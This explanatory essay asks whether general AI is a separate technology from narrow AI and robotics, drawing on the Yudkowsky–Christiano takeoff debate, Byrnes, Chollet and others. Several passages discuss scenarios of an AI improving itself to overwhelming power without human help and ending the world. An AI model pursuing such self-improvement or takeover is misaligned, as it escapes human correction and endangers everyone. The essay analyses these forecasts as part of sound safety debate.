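# Is general intelligence a separate branch of technology, or the same one as factory robotics and other narrow AI?

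## What the disagreement is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and do roughly the full range of mental work people do. Most AI built so far is narrow, meaning that each system does only one task, such as playing chess or reading postcodes. Forecasters disagree about whether AGI will come from the same technology as narrow AI. Some hold that AGI depends on a key problem that nobody has to solve to build a good factory robot or a driverless car (the separate-branch view). Others expect AGI to grow out of the same methods and investment that already produce such machines (the shared-technology view).

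The answer matters for predicting when AGI will arrive. If general intelligence shares its technology with narrow AI, progress in warehouse robots or coding tools is also evidence of progress toward AGI. If it is a separate branch, that progress is little evidence about AGI, which could arrive while factories look much as they do today. The answer also affects whether a company that wants to build general AI should expect to get there by building useful narrow products first.

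### The terms, and where "AGI" came from

Narrow AI is AI built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could play no other game. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also counts the models behind self-driving cars as narrow AI, because they show intelligence only in their own domain.

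An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that does physical work in a factory, such as welding car bodies. Many of these arms use nothing most people would call AI, because they only repeat a path that an engineer has programmed. So robotics and narrow AI overlap but are not the same.

The example for AGI has to be imaginary, because no existing system is generally accepted as one. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests a system that uses seed capital to found a company, as skilfully as the best human chief executive working only remotely. Large language models are hard to classify in these terms. GPT-3, the text predictor that OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, summarise and write simple code without separate training for each task. It was therefore much broader than Deep Blue, though much less capable than the system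 Byrnes describes. Much of the disagreement is about whether that breadth is an early form of general intelligence or a shallow imitation of it.

The term "artificial general intelligence" came out of a complaint about applied AI. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread it, told Muehlhauser (2013), in the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that as a student in the 1980s he privately called what he wanted to build "real AI". He concluded that it had little to do with what academic and industrial AI researchers were working on, and took his doctorate in mathematics instead. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects and needed a title. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that "Real AI" seemed too controversial because narrow AI is real too, so he emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him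 and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Some years later Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had already used the phrase in a 1997 article.

The main rival term was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. Goertzel objected that its natural opposite, "weak AI", would insult the people who made Deep Blue, "a rather strong chess player". He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He had doubts about his own term too, and conceded that no real intelligence will ever be totally general.

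This history supports the separate-branch view only a little. Goertzel and his colleague Bruce Klein held a first AGI workshop in Bethesda in 2006, and a full conference followed in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that many of those who came had kept their interest in AGI quiet to protect their reputations. He also admitted that a main goal of the effort was to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. So AGI in the 2000s was a separate aim with its own, rather poorly funded community. But Goertzel's label did not settle whether AGI would need its own technology, and he deliberately kept the conferences open to every approach because he thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tied the goal too closely to particular methods.

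### The exchange of September 2021

The most direct debate between the two views took place in a Discord chatroom in September 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, defended something close to the separate-branch view. Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, defended the shared-technology view. Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecast of AGI timing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined the following week and spent much of the time trying to work out where the other two differed. Richard Ngo, Carl Shulman and Rob Bensinger also contributed.

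In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution to unfold gradually, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Christiano later took over the gradualist side, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary for outsiders by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Christiano's February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* set off the 2021 exchange. "Takeoff" is the field's word for the period in which AI's effect on the world grows from modest to overwhelming.

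The essay defines "gradual" in measurable terms. Christiano predicts that world economic output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, which means growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano therefore expects a historically strange period in which AI has already transformed the economy but output does not yet double within a year. His reason is that before anybody builds a powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

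Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to respond to the essay, and on 14 September Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on it, most of it scathing. Christiano answered that evening. About an hour into their conversation, the question of separate technologies came up almost by accident. Christiano expected the world to be investing trillions of dollars in AI by the time AI became dangerous, and Yudkowsky asked whether the money would go into AGI technology or a related technology. Christiano asked what "AGI tech" meant. He could imagine a component that helped with general problem solving but was no use for anything people already did with machine learning, but he thought it unlikely because he saw it all as the same technology. Yudkowsky thought something like that component could be found, and called it the core of generality.

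According to MIRI's index of the conversations, Christiano thought GPT-3 was already AGI technology in essence and only needed to be scaled up steadily over the coming decades, while Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI or how far off it was, and that it would probably arrive as a surprise. MIRI is Yudkowsky's own institute, but Christiano said much the same about his own view in the chat. He did not feel that GPT-3 was missing a core, and he expected larger models with routine adjustments to reach AGI.

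Christiano kept asking for predictions that anyone could check within a few years. He objected that Yudkowsky had repeatedly described people who reasoned as Christiano did as having been surprised by developments such as GPT-3 and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano replied that nobody can claim a better record without stating his expectations beforehand. He would accept that their views might not lead to different predictions in the near term, as long as Yudkowsky then stopped claiming credit for foresight.

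The disagreement was also hard to bet on. Yudkowsky's firmest predictions were about what would happen after someone found the core, and he expected the world to end soon after that, when no one would be left to settle a bet. Christiano's four-year doubling was somewhat easier to bet on, but it too might be decades away. He therefore offered to bet on almost anything that could be checked sooner, such as the economic value of coding models, benchmark scores, the size of industries, or robotics. Yudkowsky mostly declined, saying that he did not think he knew much about the period before the end.

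### Three questions in one

The question of whether general intelligence and narrow AI are the same technology is poorly posed, because it can mean at least three things. One is whether they use the same methods, meaning the same kinds of neural network, training procedures and chips. Another is whether they share the same main unsolved problem, so that solving it in one area solves it in the other. A third is whether money and engineers devoted to one area also advance the other.

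Driverless taxis largely share their methods, and some of their funding, with research on general intelligence, but whether they share its unsolved problem depends on how engineers try to solve it. A driverless taxi's software learns from data with neural networks, as a language model does, and runs on similar chips. Alphabet owns both the taxi company Waymo and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky described a car that copes well with 99% of road situations but has almost no economic value because of the other 1%. One remedy he mentioned was to build new cities, fence off the roads, and let only such cars drive on them. That would work, but it would teach engineers nothing about general intelligence, because it removes the hard cases from the road without making the car more capable. Another company might try to solve the same 1% by building a model that understands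 unfamiliar situations much as a person does, and that might teach engineers a great deal about general intelligence.

Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agree on more than their tone suggests. Both expected neural networks to keep improving. Yudkowsky did not think AGI had to be made of entirely new materials, and pointed out that the Wright brothers did not need a new kind of steel to build the first aeroplane that flew. He did expect at least one large change of design beyond GPT-3, which Christiano thought unnecessary. They disagree most sharply about whether there is a separate unsolved problem, and next about the effect of spending. Christiano thought that huge spending across the field would leave little room for a neglected idea to leap ahead of everything else, while Yudkowsky thought that a great deal of money could go into AI without funding the work that mattered.

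### An arrow that both sides accept in one direction

Nobody in the exchange doubted that the methods behind an AGI could drive a car. In Yudkowsky's example, the company whose AI ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before regulators would normally have approved it. Christiano objected only to the timing. He thought driverless cars would very likely be common by the time such an AI was built, so the interesting question was whether the company could add its improvements to cars already on the road. They also disagreed about timing for factories. Yudkowsky could imagine factories that build more factories, but he expected them well after AGI, while Christiano expected them before it.

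Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether AGI will come out of work on things like cars and robots. Yudkowsky granted that such work would produce technologies an AGI project could use. He still expected AGI to come from a project explicitly trying to build it, because he thought it easier to build such a thing on purpose than by accident. Christiano expected the systems that do useful work to become steadily more useful and, at some point, general, so he did not see AGI as a separate technology to develop.

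This asymmetry determines how much a forecaster can learn about AGI from progress in robotics. Under Bayes' rule, a good year in robotics should multiply the odds that AGI is near by a ratio, the probability of such a year if AGI is near divided by its probability if AGI is far off. For example, if someone starts with odds of one to three that AGI is near and thinks a robotics breakthrough is three times as likely in that case, the breakthrough should move them to even odds. Someone who thinks robotics and AGI share a technology has reason to put the ratio well above one, because the same improvements would drive both. It stays close to one for someone who thinks AGI is a separate branch, since on that view engineers with enough driving data can get a car to drive whether or not anyone is close to AGI.

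If general intelligence is a separate branch of technology, a bad year for robotics is no more informative about it than a good one. Clumsy robots show that AGI methods have not yet reached robotics, which was already known, but someone could still find those methods soon. Anyone reassured by a humanoid robot falling over is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the shared-technology view is right.

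### How much of this is about words

Part of the disagreement is about whether the definition of AGI includes physical skill. Byrnes includes it. The algorithms he has in mind could run a company and also pilot teleoperated robots with great skill after very little practice. Other definitions cover only intellectual work. A system that could do every desk job in an insurance company but could not reliably load a dishwasher may well be an AGI by those definitions but not by Byrnes's, even if everyone agreed about what it could do. This difference alone could lead two forecasters to give dates ten years apart, which is a particular problem for forecasting questions that need a rule for deciding when AGI has arrived.

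Byrnes's wording usefully separates control from hardware. A teleoperated robot is a body that someone else has built, so the test is whether the AI can learn to control an unfamiliar body, not whether anyone can make a cheap and durable robot hand. A definition that simply required "physical work" would test both, and AGI might then be delayed because robot motors weren't good enough.

A more radical suggestion is that AGI names no technology at all. In October 2025 the philosopher Shannon Vallor described general intelligence as an outdated concept that refers to nothing real, like phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. In *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, the science blogger 4gravitons had considerable sympathy for this view, because intelligence in a computer is made up of distinct capabilities, such as memory, speed and the quality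 of what it has learned, and no rule of thumb works for every problem. But the blogger argued that AGI, like "word processor", can name a product without being a scientific concept. Word processors took over enough of what typists and secretaries did in the 1960s to change office work completely, without doing all of it. In the same sense, AGI would be a machine that handles enough intellectual tasks well enough that people use it instead of hiring someone.

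If that is right, asking whether AGI is a separate branch of technology is a little like asking whether the word processor was. The word processor combined keyboards, screens, printers and software, most of which people had developed for other purposes. This comparison seems to favor the shared-technology view and makes it easier to see how AGI could come about without a single discovery behind it, but it does not rule out such a discovery. 4gravitons thinks that a fair number of intellectual tasks go together, so that one technology might take over many of them at once. Yudkowsky's core of generality is a claim about why those tasks would go together.

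## The case that general intelligence has its own core problem

Yudkowsky thinks many intellectual tasks draw on the same abilities because in humans they clearly do. Natural selection shaped the human brain on tasks such as chipping flint hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and people later used much the same brain to design nuclear plants and spacecraft. In the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he calls whatever makes this possible "a core of overlapping somethingness". He is vague partly on purpose. In the following week's discussion (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky), he declined to name the design changes he had in mind because he did not want anyone to build such a system. Outsiders therefore have to judge the claim mostly by the argument from evolution.

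### From hand axes to nuclear plants

The argument starts with the fact that people can build nuclear plants. To do so, they have to understand nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and the behaviour of heat, which no animal ever had to master to survive. Humans therefore cannot have evolved a separate ability for each subject. Whatever they did evolve must work in many fields that had no bearing on their ancestors' survival.

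A comparison with chimpanzees suggests that the change needed for general intelligence may be small. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than a tenth of the human effect on the environment. He points out that no chimpanzee spaceship gets 10% of the way to the Moon, and no non-human primate drives a car with only ten times a person's accident rate. The car is the better example, because driving seems to need eyes and hands but little abstract thought.

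Evolution also had little time. Since the human and chimpanzee lines split, too few new genes can have spread to supply a separate skill for every science, so a modest change of design must have made many subjects learnable at once. Yudkowsky reasons that if natural selection could produce such a change without foresight, AI researchers could also find it by chance.

Yudkowsky has a separate argument that companies can build good products without finding the core, based on his reading of the AI of 2021. He thought GPT-3 and MuZero (a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance) were less deeply general than a chimpanzee, even though both could do a wide range of things no chimpanzee can. In his view, they had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns through gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network by many small corrections.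 Systems trained this way can do a lot wherever a company can collect enough data or let the system practise against itself. He therefore said he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years on, AI was a big business and AGI had still not appeared.

The evolutionary argument is strong evidence that wide generality is possible, but much weaker evidence that it needs its own technology. If humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their machinery, then an AGI and the best commercial AI of its day might share 95% of theirs. The separate branch would then be only the remaining 5%, and the dispute would be about whether people building commercial products would find it in the course of their work.

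Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether general intelligence was a separate branch at all in a later discussion with Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. Nuclear bombs differed fundamentally from earlier explosives because they used new physics, but Shah saw no comparable difference between general intelligence and what neural networks already did. If one in twenty past technologies had made a sudden jump in impact, he would start with about a 5% chance that AI would do the same and see little reason to change that estimate.

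Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought such base rates were irrelevant. He used AGI to mean an AI with whatever lets humans do biochemistry and particle physics, fields that didn't exist in their ancestors' world. He argued that once someone is building such an AI, the record of telescopes and steam engines is about as relevant as the fact that most shops don't sell books is to someone already standing in a bookshop. His argument works if the human brain differs in kind from existing neural networks, but Shah saw no reason to think it does.

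### What a multiplication factor can show

Christiano's essay argued that some AI will be mediocre at improving itself before any AI is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an example from nuclear physics. In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron in one round produces in the next. Yudkowsky said that a reactor's output behaves very differently when this factor is 0.999 than when it is 1.001.

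If each round multiplies an amount by a factor *k*, an initial amount of 1 becomes *k* to the power *n* after *n* rounds. After 1,000 rounds, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 0.37 and a factor of 1.001 gives about 2.7, roughly a sevenfold difference. After 10,000 rounds, the figures are about 0.00005 and 22,000. Although the two factors differ by only 0.2%, these results differ by a factor of nearly 500 million.

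So a tiny difference in design can produce an enormous difference in results, as long as the output feeds back into the process. Yudkowsky fairly used this against anyone who infers smooth results from smooth improvements. But the analogy assumes that AI research feeds back on itself with nothing else in short supply, and it leaves out how long a round takes. If the amount is multiplied by 1.001 each round, it needs 693 rounds to double. That takes less than a second if a round lasts a thousandth of a second, but more than thirteen years if a round is a week of research.

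The reactor analogy also poses a problem for the separate-branch view, because a small movement of the control rods can take the same reactor from 0.999 to 1.001. The analogy therefore supports a sudden jump but not a separate technology, and a company that was only improving its existing products might be the one to cross the threshold. Yudkowsky treated the two ideas as distinct. He described the system that ends the world as the first to scale with computing power, the first to contain the core, the first to pass a factor of 1, or some combination of these.

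Christiano answered by asking how long a given AI would need to improve itself to overwhelming power without human help. He guessed that this time might halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, so on that guess the world would have slow self-improvers for about thirteen years before it had a very fast one. Yudkowsky agreed that the slow kind would come first, but he didn't think it would clearly come more than two years earlier. Cotra suggested that they disagreed about the first AI that could do this at all. Any AI below that threshold would take infinitely long. Yudkowsky expected the first finite time to be short, while Christiano expected it to be long and then to shrink.

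### Brain size, elephants and dinosaurs

Christiano also disputed the evidence from chimpanzees. He argued that evolution selected them for survival and reproduction, and hardly at all for science or technology, so their uselessness is weak evidence of what a half-finished general intelligence could do if its makers wanted it to be useful. AI companies do want that, so he expected them to get useful systems well before human-level ones. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post evaluating and criticising this reply, ended with only a small shift towards a very fast takeoff and stressed how speculative the arguments on both sides are.

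Yudkowsky granted that progress should look at least somewhat different when engineers aim for generality, since humans came upon it by accident. But he did not think this was a reason to expect a smooth path. He said something halfway between GPT-3 and a human might exist, be worth a great deal of money and come first, but nobody had seen it yet. This seems an accurate description of what was known in 2021. His argument also leaves his own view as one possibility among several, since a different selection pressure could produce a different path.

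The other reply was that humans might mostly be chimpanzees with bigger brains. Christiano guessed that the main difference was brain size, or the number of neurons, along with more of the same kinds of change already under way in primates. As a rough check, he extended the relation between brain size and intelligence among humans down to a chimpanzee's brain. This gave an IQ of about 40, four standard deviations below the human average, which he thought was roughly right. Yudkowsky objected that most people who score 40 have brain damage, so they are a poor guide to what a healthy but smaller human brain would do.

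Yudkowsky's main objection was based on elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours. Christiano answered that they need big brains to run big bodies, and both he and Cotra thought that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. Yudkowsky replied that an elephant could then easily add synapses, because it already has a large head and the extra energy would be a small part of what its body uses. Large dinosaurs would have had the same advantage long before. He argued that if larger brains reliably produced more intelligence, one of these lineages should have reached human-level intelligence before hominids did. He concluded that hominids had better algorithms, which made each additional synapse more useful.

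This is a reasonable inference, but it depends on an estimate of how much intelligence would have helped a dinosaur. Cotra asked whether anyone had calculated this, and Yudkowsky did not have a calculation. Christiano thought that if primates had not been quicker, smart elephants probably would have evolved within 100 million years or so, and smart dinosaurs within several hundred million. He also mentioned that birds do a great deal of thinking with very little brain tissue. Evolution had not made every animal as clever as its energy budget allowed, so the absence of brilliant elephants was weaker evidence than it seemed.

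Yudkowsky's concession, the most important in Christiano and colleagues, also came from discussing birds and primates. Christiano said that brain size had been growing unusually fast in both lines and that chimpanzees were already about as clever as animals get, so it would be an odd coincidence if the decisive change had come only after them. Yudkowsky replied that better algorithms would produce fast growth in the cleverer lines. Cotra pointed out that this was evidence of an innovation between dinosaurs and humans, but not yet of a major one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require the later innovation in the same way, although he still expected that many changes to brain circuitry had happened in that period.

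That weakens the argument from chimpanzees considerably. If the common ancestor already had the important algorithms, then chimpanzees have the core, or most of it, and lack only the scale and culture to build spaceships. Christiano attributed the lack of chimpanzee spaceships mainly to domesticity and culture. A human raised alone wouldn't build a nuclear plant either. Yudkowsky would reply that human brains had to be general before they could use culture, and his account of the nuclear plant does allow for added mental tools that needed no new brain. But an AI trained on the written record of that culture doesn't have to accumulate it again, so AI may not repeat the human sequence.

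Both men's views allow for some changes of design along the way. Christiano would accept one as large as the switch from LSTMs (an older kind of language network) to transformers (the kind behind GPT-3), if about ten like it had come earlier in evolution. Yudkowsky said that if systems like GPT-3 stalled until somebody found a new architecture, that would support his reading of human evolution.

### Byrnes and the undiscovered algorithm

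Steven Byrnes has since made a stronger case for a core of intelligence. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of around 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. Byrnes thinks these units all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out knowing nothing and learns to see, speak, move and do science. The design has to be fairly simple, because the instructions for building the brain fit in the genome, but after decades of work nobody knows how it operates.

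This version does not depend on what changed between chimpanzees and humans. Even if a chimpanzee's cortex works exactly like ours, it still contains a powerful learning method that AI researchers have not found. Byrnes expects AGI to come from a method of that kind, and he does not expect language models to reach AGI with any amount of extra training or added software. He says he is not arguing for the claim about language models in the post, so readers who disagree with it will find only part of a case against their view.

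He objects mainly that language models get most of their ability from imitating human text. He argues that imitation produces impressive results quickly but can't go much beyond what people have already written. He contrasts language models with children who grow up without a grammatical language and invent one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained without any grammatical language would not invent one.

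Byrnes thinks that nobody will need to develop good algorithms for controlling robots, because an AGI will already be one. A person can sit down at the controls of an unfamiliar robot, work out how to use it and get much better within hours, without being redesigned first. Economists, as he describes them, expect people to develop the algorithms, while those who expect language models to become AGI think that AI systems will eventually do so.

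He expects this to happen suddenly, with little further research or computing power. Once the new method does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, he thinks it may take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years, to surpass humans in nearly everything. A single gaming graphics chip might be enough to train it to human level. He thinks it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

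One commenter under the post accepted that there may be a simple core but denied that this would make progress quick. The commenter wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet it took many years of research to get from that core to today's systems. The commenter also expected people to get a crude version of the brain's method working on an enormous cluster, perhaps joined to a language model, long before they had a version that could train on a gaming chip. On this view, a simple core can exist without a sudden jump in progress, and most of Byrnes's dramatic numbers depend on that jump.

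Byrnes had to explain why no one has found the algorithm when so much money is at stake. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. But he notes that wheels on suitcases came surprisingly late, and that researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Neither problem attracted anything like the money that now goes into AI, so these cases are better evidence that a long delay is possible than that it is likely.

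### How much delay a new method would bring

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander asks how much later AGI would arrive if language models could never become AGI and somebody had to invent a new approach. The post names Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, but does not mention Byrnes. LeCun thinks the industry's focus on language models is leading it to a dead end and wants systems that reason better about the physical world, according to NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026).

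Alexander estimates the delay with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Transformers appeared in 2017, nine years before the post, so the next advance of that size should be about nine years away. An advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, should be about sixteen years away. He gives a 25% chance that the wait will be under three years for a transformer-sized advance and under five for one the size of deep learning.

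His numbers fit a simple formula. If *a* years have passed since the last such advance, the chance of waiting at least *x* more is *a*/(*a* + *x*). The next one therefore has an even chance of arriving within *a* years, and a 25% chance of arriving within a third of *a*. That third is three years if nine have passed, and a little over five if sixteen have. The estimate depends heavily on which past advance one picks. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early layered neural network. Another change that deep would have a 25% chance of arriving within about twenty years, and an even chance of taking at least 59. He thinks AGI won't need one, because the brain is itself a neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how it learns.

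This is a good reply to people who argue that AGI is indefinitely far off because it needs a new approach. It has little force against Byrnes, whose range of 5 to 25 years includes both of Alexander's central estimates. The two disagree about what to watch in the meantime. Alexander expects the laboratories to keep scaling language models for as long as that works. If it stops working, he expects them to try alternatives they already have, and progress to resume from the same point at about the same speed. Byrnes expects the new method to look worse than language models until shortly before AGI arrives, and he thinks progress in language models is almost no help in predicting when that will be.

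### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, has made the idea of a missing ingredient easier to test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills across a range of tasks. His measure accounts for the system's prior knowledge, how much it practised, and how far the new tasks differ from those it practised. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because engineers can increase it by building in knowledge or adding training data. By this standard, a welding robot could become faster and more precise every year without becoming more intelligent.

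Chollet's ARC-AGI tests try to measure how efficiently a test-taker learns new skills. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025). ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. When it came out, people could solve all of its games and the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026).

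Those scores were good evidence for the separate-branch view until later models scored far higher on both tests. How strongly the higher scores indicate an ability to learn depends partly on whether the models used the standard setup or one that engineers had adapted to the test.

The choice of setup matters under Chollet's definition because help from engineers counts as knowledge the system did not have to acquire. Software that only lets a model keep its notes between moves supplies very little of the answer, but building in how such games usually work supplies a good deal. The standard setup is the safer guide to what a model can do with an unfamiliar problem.

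Someone who still believes in a missing core can attribute the later gains to practice. Developers had months to train on similar puzzles after each test appeared, and Chollet's definition discounts skill gained that way. The scores from before they had that chance, 3% and under 1%, are closer to what he wants to measure. Comparing those scores with people's is somewhat unfair to the models, though, because an adult playing one of these games for the first time has decades of experience with objects, obstacles and goals. If models that had mastered all the earlier tests scored low on the first day of a new one, that would be new evidence for a missing core, while a high score would leave little support for the idea.

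## The case that it is all one technology

Christiano's argument depends more on who pays for AI than on how brains work. In the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano, he doubts that a component of general intelligence could be useless for existing products, because "it's all the same stuff". He therefore expects somebody to notice the component's benefit and spend money on it long before it is good enough to produce AGI.

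Money matters to the argument because Christiano also thought that heavily funded fields improve in small steps. Yudkowsky reasoned that, if both ideas were right, the AI that ends the world would have to be a clear example of a technology already earning trillions of dollars. It could not come from an unusual part of the field where one company spent a billion dollars before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Christiano agreed with this prediction but thought they could make it more precise.

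He insisted only that earlier systems could do nearly the same things, not that one of them would contain 90% of the same technology. A new component is therefore a problem for his view only if it produces a large jump in what the best system can do.

Yudkowsky thought such components existed. He gave the example of an AI system that doesn't work at all until its builders learn about batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a manageable range during training. Christiano said this happened all the time in individual projects, but he did not expect it of the best system in the field, because its builders would already have made the easy improvements.

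He thinks even the transformer was a fairly small step. In the discussion by Christiano and colleagues, he recalls that an LSTM with routine fixes was only about a factor of three behind a transformer at predicting text. He also cites an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to train a network to a fixed standard halved in a little over a year. If text prediction was improving as fast, a threefold advantage equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

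Yudkowsky replied that the decisive technology might work on less popular tasks, and improve much faster there, without producing a big jump on the tasks people were already measuring. A graph of existing benchmarks would not show that improvement. But this would require a large and valuable ability that hardly anyone was yet trying to build, which Christiano found hard to believe.

### Hanson's economy and Drexler's services

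Hanson argued for an economist's version of this view in 2008. He thought minds are good at many things mainly because they contain many separate skills and pieces of knowledge. In most industries, innovation consists of small improvements that spread from firm to firm. He therefore expected many organisations to build AI bit by bit, buying and copying one another's parts, and thought it very unlikely that a single project would outgrow the rest of the world economy.

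Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, and Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, thinks this probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes) had refuted Hanson's expectation of smooth progress in separate domains. He also counted them against his own view, because the years from 2015 to 2020 fit Hanson's picture even less than Yudkowsky had predicted.

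GPT-3's breadth is a much bigger problem for Hanson's view than for Christiano's. If people have to assemble general ability one field at a time, a text predictor should not be as broad as GPT-3 was. Christiano's view didn't depend on that assumption, because he thought one model could be broad and still improve gradually, with people paying a little more for each version.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a third version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He suggested that general capability might arrive as a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded job such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some services would do AI research and develop new ones. Once the collection could produce a service for any new task, it would be as general as an AGI, although no single machine in it would have all the abilities or pursue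 its own goals across every field.

If Drexler is right, AGI is not a separate branch of technology because it is not a separate product. The software that controls a factory robot would be one service among thousands, and its makers would use the same automated research as everyone else. His argument is weakest on cost, because companies will build a thousand narrow services only if that is cheaper than building one broad model and selling it for a thousand purposes. GPT-3, released a year later, was an early sign that the broad model might be cheaper. But customers can still use a broad model for bounded jobs, so Drexler could be right about how people use the services even if he is wrong about how companies build them.

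### Why a crowded field should move smoothly

In his follow-up discussion with colleagues, Christiano bases his economic reasoning on two beliefs. The first is that making a technology valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he regards as a strong regularity in the history of technology. The second, of which he is slightly less sure, is that larger rewards attract more people. Either belief would be enough to make it unlikely that someone will suddenly invent something enormously valuable with little investment.

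In a simple model of this idea, the size of the jumps in a field depends on how lumpy the discoveries are (whether there are many small improvements to find or a few large ones) and how much work people have already done. When few people have worked on a problem, a well-funded newcomer can make ten easy improvements at once, which looks like a leap to outsiders. After thousands of people have worked on it, most of the easy improvements are gone.

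Averaging across subfields also makes total progress steadier. Suppose a subfield has a one-in-five chance each year of an advance worth five units, and otherwise stands still. It gains one unit a year on average, with a standard deviation of two, so its relative variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) is 200%. Now take *n* such subfields, equally important and independent of one another. Their average total progress grows in proportion to *n*, but the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of *n*, because good years in some subfields offset bad years in others. The relative variation of the total is therefore 200% divided by the square root of *n*, which is 20% for 100 subfields and 2% for 10,000.

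This works only if no subfield matters much more than the rest. In general, the relative variation is the 200% multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared shares, where a share is the fraction of the total impact that one subfield carries. If one subfield carries half of the impact and 99 others divide the remaining half equally, the relative variation is about 100%, five times as high as with equal shares. Adding more small subfields cannot bring it below 100%, because the large one produces that much variation by itself. A reader of the published exchange made this point about the atomic bomb, which was perhaps a small jump in military technology averaged over every kind of weapon but mattered far more than most weapons.

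The averaging argument also assumes that the subfields progress independently. If translation, coding and robotics all use the same technology, one new architecture can improve all three in the same year, so averaging over applications smooths progress much less than the square-root rule implies. Christiano's claim that they are all one technology therefore weakens one of his reasons for expecting smooth progress.

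Christiano can avoid this by averaging over improvements to the shared technology instead of over its uses. He seems to have had that in mind, because he said that each change of architecture was having a smaller effect than the last and that the law of large numbers was at work. But he was describing deep learning up to 2021, and the law of large numbers does not guarantee that the next improvement will also be small.

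The same reader suggested the causation might run the other way. A field with many small improvements left can employ many people, because ordinary talent is enough and the work pays, while a field with only a few large discoveries left would employ few. If so, the large number of AI researchers reflects the kind of progress the field is making now, and is only weak evidence that no large discovery remains. Yudkowsky accepted that new technology often takes a lot of work, but he thought core researchers seldom work well in groups of more than 50, so a hundred times the money might not produce a hundred times the progress on the problem that mattered.

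Christiano put research spending in 2021 at around $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, far below the trillions he expected later. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen because it went well. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in its whole history to spending $1 trillion in a single year, because the field would not have had time to make the easy improvements first.

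Yudkowsky doubted that investors would put money into AI in time. That week markets were falling on news about Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer, though he had been reading about its troubles for several weeks. Investors had also been slow to react to Covid. He asked why investment in AI should come early and grow smoothly if full-time traders can be late. Christiano pointed out that the market had dropped only 1.5% between Friday and Tuesday, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the larger swings in shares more closely tied to Evergrande.

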